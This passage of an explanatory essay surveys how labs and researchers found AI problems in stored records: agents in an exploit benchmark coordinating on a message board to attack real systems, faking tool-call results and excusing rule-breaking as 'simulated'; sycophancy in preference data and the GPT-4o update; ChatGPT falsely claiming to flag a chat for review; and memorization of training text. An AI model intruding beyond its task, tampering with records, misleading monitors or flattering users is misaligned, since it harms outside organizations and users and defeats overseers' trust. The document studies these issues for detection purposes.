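A simpler sign was in OpenAI's old evaluation scores. The incident arose during ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of these tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with no legitimate way to finish went looking for illegitimate ones. Kirgis and colleagues found faulty benchmark tasks by listing the ones that almost no agent solved, and the same list for ExploitGym would have identified most of the tasks that led agents to the message board. (Some of the 198 may be merely very hard, so the list would have been a place to start reading.)

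OpenAI had already run chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI and Anthropic later tested their monitors on the stored transcripts and found that most would have caught most of the activity. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the company's most serious incident because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated.

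### How METR found out what it had not seen

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the transcripts. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how much evidence the investigators had at each point.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
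| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Signs of known steps in the intrusion | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | As before | Roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Mainly by any mention of the message board's location | A little over 90% |

The set of 285 transcripts looked large because many of them ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), far more than three people could read in a few days. The investigators could not have learned from these transcripts that most of the activity was somewhere else.

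METR discovered that the transcripts were incomplete by comparing them with its copy of the message board. An agent must have written each message, so complete transcripts would include the moment when it did. During its second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the writer of only three of those 15. OpenAI searched harder and found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and could trace 25%. The true share was probably a little higher, since the search sometimes missed messages that were in the transcripts.

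This happened because OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion steps it already knew about, which could miss agents that took part in other ways. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly, looking for any reference to the message board's location in the ExploitGym runs from July 7 to July 13. METR drew another 100 messages and repeated the test. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent, leaving one unexplained.

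With the fuller set, METR could follow the large projects that agents had organized among themselves, which had been hard to piece together when most of the participants were missing. METR had also taken "PHASEONE", a label that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked the recorded result of some of their own tool calls, in what seem to have been small tests. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this. METR found it by following up that sweep, and then wrote a new one aimed at tampering. Even with the fuller set, the new sweep missed tampering by the agent that had started the message board.

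METR could easily have published much earlier, with an account based on less than a third of the relevant activity and a warning about the gaps. On August 3 it asked for broader data but offered to proceed with what it had if it could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take much longer, and reversed that decision only after the tracing test.

Even the final figure of 90% applies only within limits that OpenAI set. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It didn't cover the incidents during training in May or OpenAI's response. METR therefore couldn't check the trends that OpenAI reported from its training records.

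METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. Even when an archive is complete, the analysis can omit data. One of these agents left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

### The transcripts Anthropic had missed

METR was going to investigate Anthropic's incidents as well. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff came across a set of runs with internet access that the July review had left out. They scanned these runs and found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest incident known until then.

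The July review relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and which records to open. Anthropic says it chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The review missed the January transcript because that run was never selected for examination.

This kind of error is easy to overlook in a published result because an exact count can look complete. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 evaluation runs was an exact count of the runs it had reviewed, but nobody knew that there were more it should have reviewed. METR could check its transcripts against the message board. Anthropic had no such list of runs that had reached the internet, although network logs might have served as one. The gap was found only because staff were assembling records for an outsider, not because they were looking for more incidents.

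Disclosing quickly was still reasonable, because real organizations had to deal with intruders' access, and waiting until September would have left them unaware of it for another month. But the July wording was weak. Anthropic could have said how it had selected the runs, so that readers would know the total might change.

Anthropic's next search was the much broader one mentioned earlier, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. It included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (a group that tests models for dangerous abilities) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This reduction in reading is the main advantage of scanning in two stages. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater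 severity. Together, the four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful but weak test, because a scanner that catches only 80% of incidents would still catch all four about 41% of the time. The four cases were also similar, since all came from exercises built by the same partner and all involved a connection that should not have been there. A different kind of incident could be harder to find. For example, if an agent damaged a system inside Anthropic's own network, its transcript might contain no public address for the first stage to flag.

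Anthropic had separately run automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its own isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking through them to reach something outside. It did find several faulty set-ups that models had made use of without compromising any outside system. A search that finds no new incident can still turn up faults like these, which are worth fixing before an agent does something worse with them.

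By September Anthropic had also withdrawn its first explanation, that the models had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and it searched its training records for the origin of their reasoning. An AI judge flagged training episodes in which a model recognized a rule and then argued its way around it, a behaviour Anthropic had not previously tracked closely. It flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes across five models and three stages of training, and the rate did not increase during training for any model. A narrower search looked for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because it said its surroundings were simulated. These appeared in about 0.025% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, and most were in computer tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable.

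These results make OpenAI's rising curves harder to use as a warning. The two companies measured different behaviours with different tools, so their rates aren't comparable. But Anthropic's models took harmful actions on real systems even though the related behaviour had been flat or falling during training, so a lab that waited for an upward trend would not have investigated. Anthropic also missed some clearer signals. In some cases, its monitors flagged faulty training environments but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer.

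## Sycophancy and other habits in preference data, rewards and user feedback

Just as a flawed training environment can reward an agent for breaking a rule, people can reward a chatbot for a bad habit when they choose between two of its answers. No single choice has to look wrong, because the answer that agrees with the person may well be the better one. Sycophancy shows up only across thousands of such choices, which developers already store as preference data.

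### Agreement in Anthropic's old comparisons

In 2022 Anthropic released hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowd workers compared responses from an AI assistant and picked the one they preferred. Developers use comparisons like these to train a preference model, which predicts what raters will choose and supplies a reward for reinforcement learning. The dataset records which response the workers picked but not why, and a preference model reduces the raters' reasons to a single score.

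Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined this dataset to find out whether raters had rewarded agreement. They had already tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the feedback was an obvious possible cause.

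The team drew 15,000 comparisons at random from the part of the dataset about helpfulness. With suggestions from Claude 2, they settled on 24 questions about how two responses might differ, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or more concise. One question asked which response agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated, and another asked the same about views the user had only implied. GPT-4 answered every question for every pair, which comes to 360,000 labels, and nobody had to collect a new human preference. (The main results merge the two questions about agreement because their effects were hard to separate, which is presumably why the paper counts 23 features.)

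Counting how often the more agreeable response won would not have settled the matter, because agreeable responses may also be friendlier or better written. Logistic regression deals with this by giving each feature its own weight. For each pair, a feature has the value +1 if response A shows more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are alike. The regression multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

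P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the weight for agreeing with the user is 0.24 and the weight for truthfulness is 0.16. (These weights are invented, though the first one matches the largest effects in the real data.)

| How the responses differ | Score | Chance that the rater picks A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They don't | 0 | 50% |
| A agrees more with the user | 0.24 | 56% |
| A is more truthful | 0.16 | 54% |
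| A agrees more with the user, B is more truthful | 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 | 52% |

In the last row, raters value truth but still pick the less truthful response slightly more often than not. Fitting the regression reverses this calculation, starting with the raters' choices and finding the weights that best explain them. Pairs that differ in agreement but not in friendliness make it possible to separate the effects of the two. Sharma and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which starts by assuming that every weight is close to zero, so a feature gets a large weight only if the data support it.

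In the real data, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points. Agreement with the user remained among the most predictive features when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or one of the other features, though an authoritative tone predicted the choice better in some of these checks. Raters also favoured truthful responses, all else equal. The regression, which used a short list of readable features, predicted 71.3% of choices held out from fitting, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (about 72%).

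But the feature covers more than sycophancy. If a user who has said she is vegetarian asks for a recipe, the response without meat agrees better with her preferences and is also the better answer. GPT-4 gave the same label to this kind of agreement and to flattery of a mistaken belief, so the weight combines the two in unknown proportions.

In a separate experiment on mistaken beliefs alone, Sharma and colleagues compared two kinds of response to 266 common misconceptions: corrections and persuasive responses that agreed with the user. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the truthful explanation less reliably as the misconceptions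 got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so they probably erred because they missed a false argument, not because they enjoyed flattery. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response from 4,096 drafts for its high score on another preference model.

It is less clear how much of this skew reached the assistants. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to slant its feedback towards what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers drew up to 32 responses from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

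*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct view of those stages by measuring 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every later checkpoint. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, as well as training on preferences, so preference data is probably only one source of this behaviour.

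Two of the five reasons explain why nobody had noticed the pattern in hh-rlhf. Other researchers had suggested by 2021 that training on human judgements could produce sycophancy, but nobody had tested this idea on the dataset. The dataset also had no measure of agreement, and before language models could label text reliably, creating one would have meant paying people to reread thousands of conversations.

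### Features that nobody listed beforehand

A regression like this one can only find habits that someone thought to list. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) drew its list from the data instead.

Their method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such numbers into a few recurring components, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match. They use the raters' choices only after this, in a logistic regression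 that also accounts for response length, since raters often favour longer responses.

The team applied this to seven existing datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between models | Refuses the request | −31 |
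| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Frames things optimistically, without critique | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

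The LMArena result is the most serious. When the researchers read pairs in which the refusal feature was strong, one response had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Visitors overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe one. An ordinary win rate would hide this, because it adds votes against refusals to votes about everything else. (The description is a little too narrow. The feature appears in 16% of pairs, but an AI judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8%.)

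Movva and colleagues then tested whether these votes had an effect. They trained a reward model (another name for a preference model) on the LMArena votes. It picked the safe response only 8.9% of the time on a safety benchmark where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model, its score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the benchmark's other parts. This is stronger evidence than a regression can give, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the result changed with it. However, the evidence is about a reward model, not a chatbot trained with one.

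Reversing the suspect votes also changed LMArena's ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Overall, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A developer who used the original ranking to choose between two versions of a model could have chosen the less safe one.

The sustainability result shows that such a list is easy to misread. Raters marked down environmental advice because it was off topic, as most of the prompts were about something else. Dislike of the advice itself seems unlikely, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalize the topic itself, even where a user needs the advice.

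The method can miss sycophancy because its embeddings cover only the responses, and whether a response is sycophantic often depends on the prompt. For example, "Yes, that's a sound plan" is flattery only if the plan is unsound. The prompt was left out because adding it did not improve predictions. Optimism without critique, which raters in Community Alignment rewarded, is about as close to sycophancy as a feature can come without the prompt. Sharma and colleagues had to specify agreement as a feature in advance, but their labels took the whole conversation into account.

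A dataset also can't reveal a preference about something that never varies in it. If both responses in every pair flatter the user, the raters' choices contain no information about flattery. Participants in Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the responses they saw varied in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four answers reflecting different values, and those differed in content. A reviewer can check which traits vary before looking at the votes, since the first half of the method doesn't use them.

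### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had more evidence than old comparisons when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

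Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence that could have borne on sycophancy.

| Evidence before launch | What it indicated | What limited it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations of ability and behaviour | The model generally looked good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model | Those users seemed to like it | It measured approval, and agreement can win approval |
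| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | A useful sign of quality, so OpenAI added them as a reward | They can favour agreeable answers |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

The company's separate safety evaluations helped little because they focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause, whereas here the user was at risk.

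OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched the update. This was a mistake, as the company later acknowledged, but an understandable one. Three signals were positive and one was vague, and a lab would release very little if it delayed every update that someone found slightly odd. But the positive signals were not independent. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then tested it on users' reactions, so a habit that pleased people would have improved both, and the good A/B test results were close to what one would expect from a sycophantic model.

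Someone could also have turned the testers' complaint into a hypothesis that the new model agreed with mistaken users more often than the old one. They could have tested it by running both models on the same few hundred prompts and having an AI judge compare the answers. Sharma and colleagues had published tests of this kind 18 months earlier. Those tests might not have caught everything, since they measure behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer, and some of the worst behaviour in April was emotional. But they would at least have given the people at the launch meeting a number to weigh against the A/B test results.

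OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of the decision. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment. Retraining the model without the thumbs ratings and measuring the difference would settle the question, but OpenAI's account doesn't include that experiment.

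OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations, which it had lacked, to its launch process. It also committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. The second change is harder to keep, because on the day of a launch the A/B results will usually look more solid than the impression.

### A classifier that could have flagged a delusional conversation

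A measure helps only if someone applies it. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying users' emotional well-being, which flag behavior such as a chatbot validating whatever the user feels. OpenAI did not commit to using them on its own product, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (2025).

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later applied some of these classifiers to conversations between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman. Over about three weeks and more than a million words, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks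 and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, Futurism reports.

Adler told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*) that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect this, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

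Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts, and received mostly generic replies, some of them about personalization settings. ChatGPT had told him several times that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. A keyword search for that false claim might have found the conversation without a classifier. So nobody was searching the conversations for this pattern, and the staff who read his reports didn't take them seriously enough.

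Adler's test doesn't show how useful the classifiers would have been in practice. He applied them to a conversation he already knew had gone badly, and the press accounts don't compare the results with those for ordinary conversations. ChatGPT often agrees with people. If the classifiers also found unwavering agreement in 70% of messages about holiday plans, finding it in 85% of the messages in this conversation would be poor evidence of a delusion.

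These cases are also hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a figure that Santa Clara University cites. That is 70 people in a group of 100,000. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 63 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, for a precision of 6%. Reviewers would have to read about 17 conversations to find each person who might need help. That may be worth doing, and the false alarms should fall considerably if the classifier is combined with other records, such as very long conversations or a complaint to support, both of which were present in Brooks's case.

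The estimate itself comes from OpenAI, and Adler has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

### From a word count to a reward signal

OpenAI did trace another habit from users' conversations to its cause, but it took two attempts. The first was the November 2025 count described at the start. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics and, at a researcher's request, included "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this alarming and apparently didn't investigate further.

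A few months later, after GPT-5.4 came out, staff and users noticed many more mentions of these creatures. This time OpenAI split the mentions by the personality the user had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

Those two shares imply that the word was about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy setting as elsewhere. Dividing Nerdy's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives 66.7 / 2.5, or about 26.7, while the same division for all other responses gives 33.3 / 97.5, or about 0.34. If Nerdy responses had contained the word as often as other responses did, total mentions would have been about a third of what they were.

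The split showed where the model mentioned goblins, but not why. Its instructions for the Nerdy personality were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which alone might have led it to talk about goblins. But the word "goblin" had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying it.

To find out, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs in its rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing outputs for the same task was important because some tasks call for fantasy creatures and may also earn higher rewards for unrelated reasons.

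This analysis resembles Sharma and colleagues' study of human raters, but it examines a reward instead of raters and one feature instead of 24. It has a similar weakness, because outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the effect of goblins from the effect of playfulness by replacing the goblin in each output with an ordinary comparison and scoring both versions, but its account doesn't mention such a test. The account also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores, so the 76.2% shows a consistent direction but not how strongly the reward favoured goblins.

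OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions, so the reward could not directly explain why goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen that personality. The company therefore measured how often the words appeared at successive points in training, with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy outputs to the rest. This is plausible, but another reward that favoured the words everywhere could have produced similar increases.

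The habit could persist through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for it or its successor to imitate. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", so the model was also learning the habit by imitation. A wider search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so someone has to read the matches before deleting anything.

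OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. The drop is weak evidence about the cause, because two-thirds of the mentions had come from Nerdy responses, and most of those would have disappeared with the setting whatever had happened in training. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence. It never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the explanation that the habit was by then in the training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions when the model was used in Codex.

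The November count didn't lead to the answer partly because it was a total. It showed that use of the word had risen by 175%, but not which users were seeing it or which part of training had changed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the mentions were already concentrated in one personality in November, so splitting the count by personality might not have found the answer then. But it would have taken little work, since it needed only the conversations already counted and the personality setting each user had chosen.

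The other obstacle was that the company judged the finding by how much harm the word could do. Mentioning goblins in an answer is almost harmless, so the count gave nobody a reason to keep investigating, and staff who investigated every odd word would never finish. But the cause was a reward that favoured something its designers hadn't intended, and such a reward could as easily have favoured flattery or false confidence. A sudden rise right after a launch is worth a second query even when the behaviour is harmless, because it is evidence of an unintended change in training.

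## Memorization and learning stages in old outputs, scores and checkpoints

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a training reward after counting the word separately for each personality. Researchers similarly made several discoveries about memorization by sorting old results differently or by applying a new measure to a model already in use for months. A finished model's weights are also a record, because they hold traces of the training text and anyone with a copy can test them again.

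### Training text in GPT-2 and Copilot

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined whether outsiders could recover its training text. OpenAI had not published the training data, but the data came from public web pages, so the team could check what they found.

*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a way to find memorized training text in a model's outputs. Researchers had GPT-2 write many passages, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A very low perplexity can mean that the model has memorized the passage. On their first attempt, the researchers could confirm nine passages as training text.

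Perplexity alone is unreliable, because some text, such as one word repeated fifty times, is easy to predict without being memorized. The team also compared GPT-2's predictions with those of smaller versions of it. A small model can predict a repeated word about as well as a large one, but it has less room to store rare passages, so a passage that only the large model predicts well is more likely to be memorized. The team also prompted GPT-2 with snippets of ordinary web text. With these changes, the team recovered hundreds of passages from the same model.

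Nobody had seen this memorization earlier because nobody had asked about it, and there was no established way to pick memorized passages out of many outputs. The team was deliberately trying to extract training text, so its results don't show how often ordinary users receive memorized text.

GitHub could answer that question for its coding assistant, Copilot, because nearly 300 employees had used it in an internal trial and the company had logged its suggestions. *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021) compared the logged Python suggestions with Copilot's training code. "Words" in the table include punctuation marks and brackets, and an average line of code has about ten words.

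| Step | Suggestions left |
| --- | --- |
| All Python suggestions in the study | 453,780 |
| Keep those that share a sequence of at least 60 words with the training code | 473 |
| Remove near-repeats of other cases | 185 |
| Remove repetitive strings, standard lists (such as prime numbers) and very common ways of writing something | 41 |

GitHub classed the remaining 41 as recitations. They amount to about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a developer used Copilot. All 41 appeared in at least ten different public files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. One was the text of a common software licence, which had appeared more than 700,000 times during training. Copilot mostly recited at the start of a file, where it had little of the user's code as context.

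The figure of 41 is a lower bound on copying. The filter would have excluded a suggestion that copied 50 words exactly, and might have excluded one that copied a whole function but renamed its variables. The last step in the table also depended on judgement, so GitHub published the flagged passages for others to sort differently. The recitations were already in the trial logs, but finding them required comparing the logs with the training code, and few people outside a developer have access to both.

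### Test scores sorted by date

An overall test score combines answers that a model recalls from training with ones it works out, but sorting the same results by the date of each problem can help separate them. If a model's training data ends in September 2021, it may have memorized the solution to a problem from 2019 but not one from 2022. A model that works out its answers should score about as well on both, so a sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that some of its correct answers to earlier problems came from memory.

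In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and none of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) extended this test to about 8,100 Codeforces problems and more than 800 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles. The researchers ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo themselves, but a lab that had kept its results for each problem would only need to add the problems' release dates to do the same analysis.

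A drop may have causes other than memorization. Newer problems may be harder or cover topics that were rare in the training data, and the tests may have changed. On Codeforces, the median length of the inputs in the public test cases rose from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. The cutoff is also imprecise, since OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4 saw a small amount of later data.

Roberts and colleagues therefore added a second variable, the number of times a problem's name or ID appears in public code on GitHub. A model has had more chances to memorize a problem that appears often. If newer problems were simply harder, this number should be related to success in the same way on both sides of the cutoff. The table shows how the odds of passing a Codeforces test case change with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of GitHub appearances, after adjusting for the problem's difficulty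 rating.

| Model | Problems before the cutoff (95% interval) | Problems after the cutoff (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +4.5% (+3.9% to +5.1%) | 0.0% (−1.4% to +1.4%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.5% (+1.9% to +3.1%) | +1.4% (−0.2% to +3.0%) |

For GPT-4 this is good evidence of memorization. The effect disappears at the cutoff, and the two intervals are far apart, so the smaller number of later problems can't easily explain the difference. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the intervals overlap and the evidence is much weaker.

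The Project Euler results fit the same explanation. The researchers asked for the final number without any code, and neither model solved any of the later problems. Many of these puzzles require long calculations, so if a model immediately outputs the right number, that number was quite possibly in its training data.

One check did not support the memorization explanation. If models had memorized the problems that were common on GitHub, one might expect them to recall those problems' titles more often, but they did not. The study also can't show how many of GPT-4's earlier passes came from memory. The link between how common a problem was on GitHub and how often models solved it shows that memory helped, but a model that partly remembers a solution may still have to work out the rest.

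### The chance of reproducing a passage

Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. The standard test uses greedy decoding, in which the model adds the most likely token at each step. The same prompt then always gives the same output, so the result is a yes or a no. Chatbots, however, usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so they can continue the same text in many ways.

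Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a measure that other researchers had developed for this case. It gives the probability that a model will produce an exact continuation, which for 50 tokens is the product of 50 probabilities:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the true first token, p₂ is the probability it gives to the true second token if the first was right, and so on. Nobody needs to sample anything. The researcher runs the real passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each actual token and multiplies. (Cooper and colleagues let the model choose only among its 40 likeliest tokens at each step, a common setting.)

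A few invented cases show how this can disagree with the greedy test.

| Probabilities of the true tokens | Greedy attempt | Chance per random sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 50 have 99% | Succeeds | 61% |
| 49 have 99%, and one has 40% where a wrong token has 55% | Fails | 24% |
| All 50 have 60% | Succeeds | About 1 in 124 billion |

In the second case, the greedy test would classify the passage as not memorized, even though a user who asked four times would probably see it. In the third, the passage counts as memorized, even though a user who sampled from the model would almost never see it.

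Even a small probability matters if people sample often enough. A passage with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent samples (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), though a single greedy attempt could easily miss it. This assumes that every sample begins with the right opening text, which is likely for a famous first line but unlikely for a passage in the middle of a novel.

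Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This rule is stricter than it looks, because a 50-token passage meets it only if the model gives the tokens an average probability of about 87% each. To check that ordinary fluency could not produce such high probabilities, the researchers tested models on books the models could not have memorized. One was a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from boilerplate such as the copyright notice, the most probable of its approximately 62,000 passages had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion. The researchers also tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could reproduce only some widely quoted passages, including lines from the King James Bible.

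### Whole books behind a low average

Cooper and colleagues used this measure to test 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They took a passage of about 100 tokens, used the first half as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would generate the second half. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which makes about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

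Earlier studies mostly sampled passages at random from a whole collection and reported an average. Measured this way, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. That could mean the model has memorized a few sentences of every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing of the others (if the books are about the same length). Companies facing copyright lawsuits have cited low averages like this as evidence that memorization is a rare fault, but the distinction matters in court because copyright law is concerned with particular works.

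The results differed greatly from book to book. The table gives the share of each book's text that lies in at least one 50-token passage with the stated probability or higher. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | 1% or higher | 10% or higher | 50% or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
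| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized effectively all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The models had memorized little or nothing of most of the other books.

Extracting a book in 50-token pieces would require half of the book as prompts, so the researchers also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening alone. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a fragment of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

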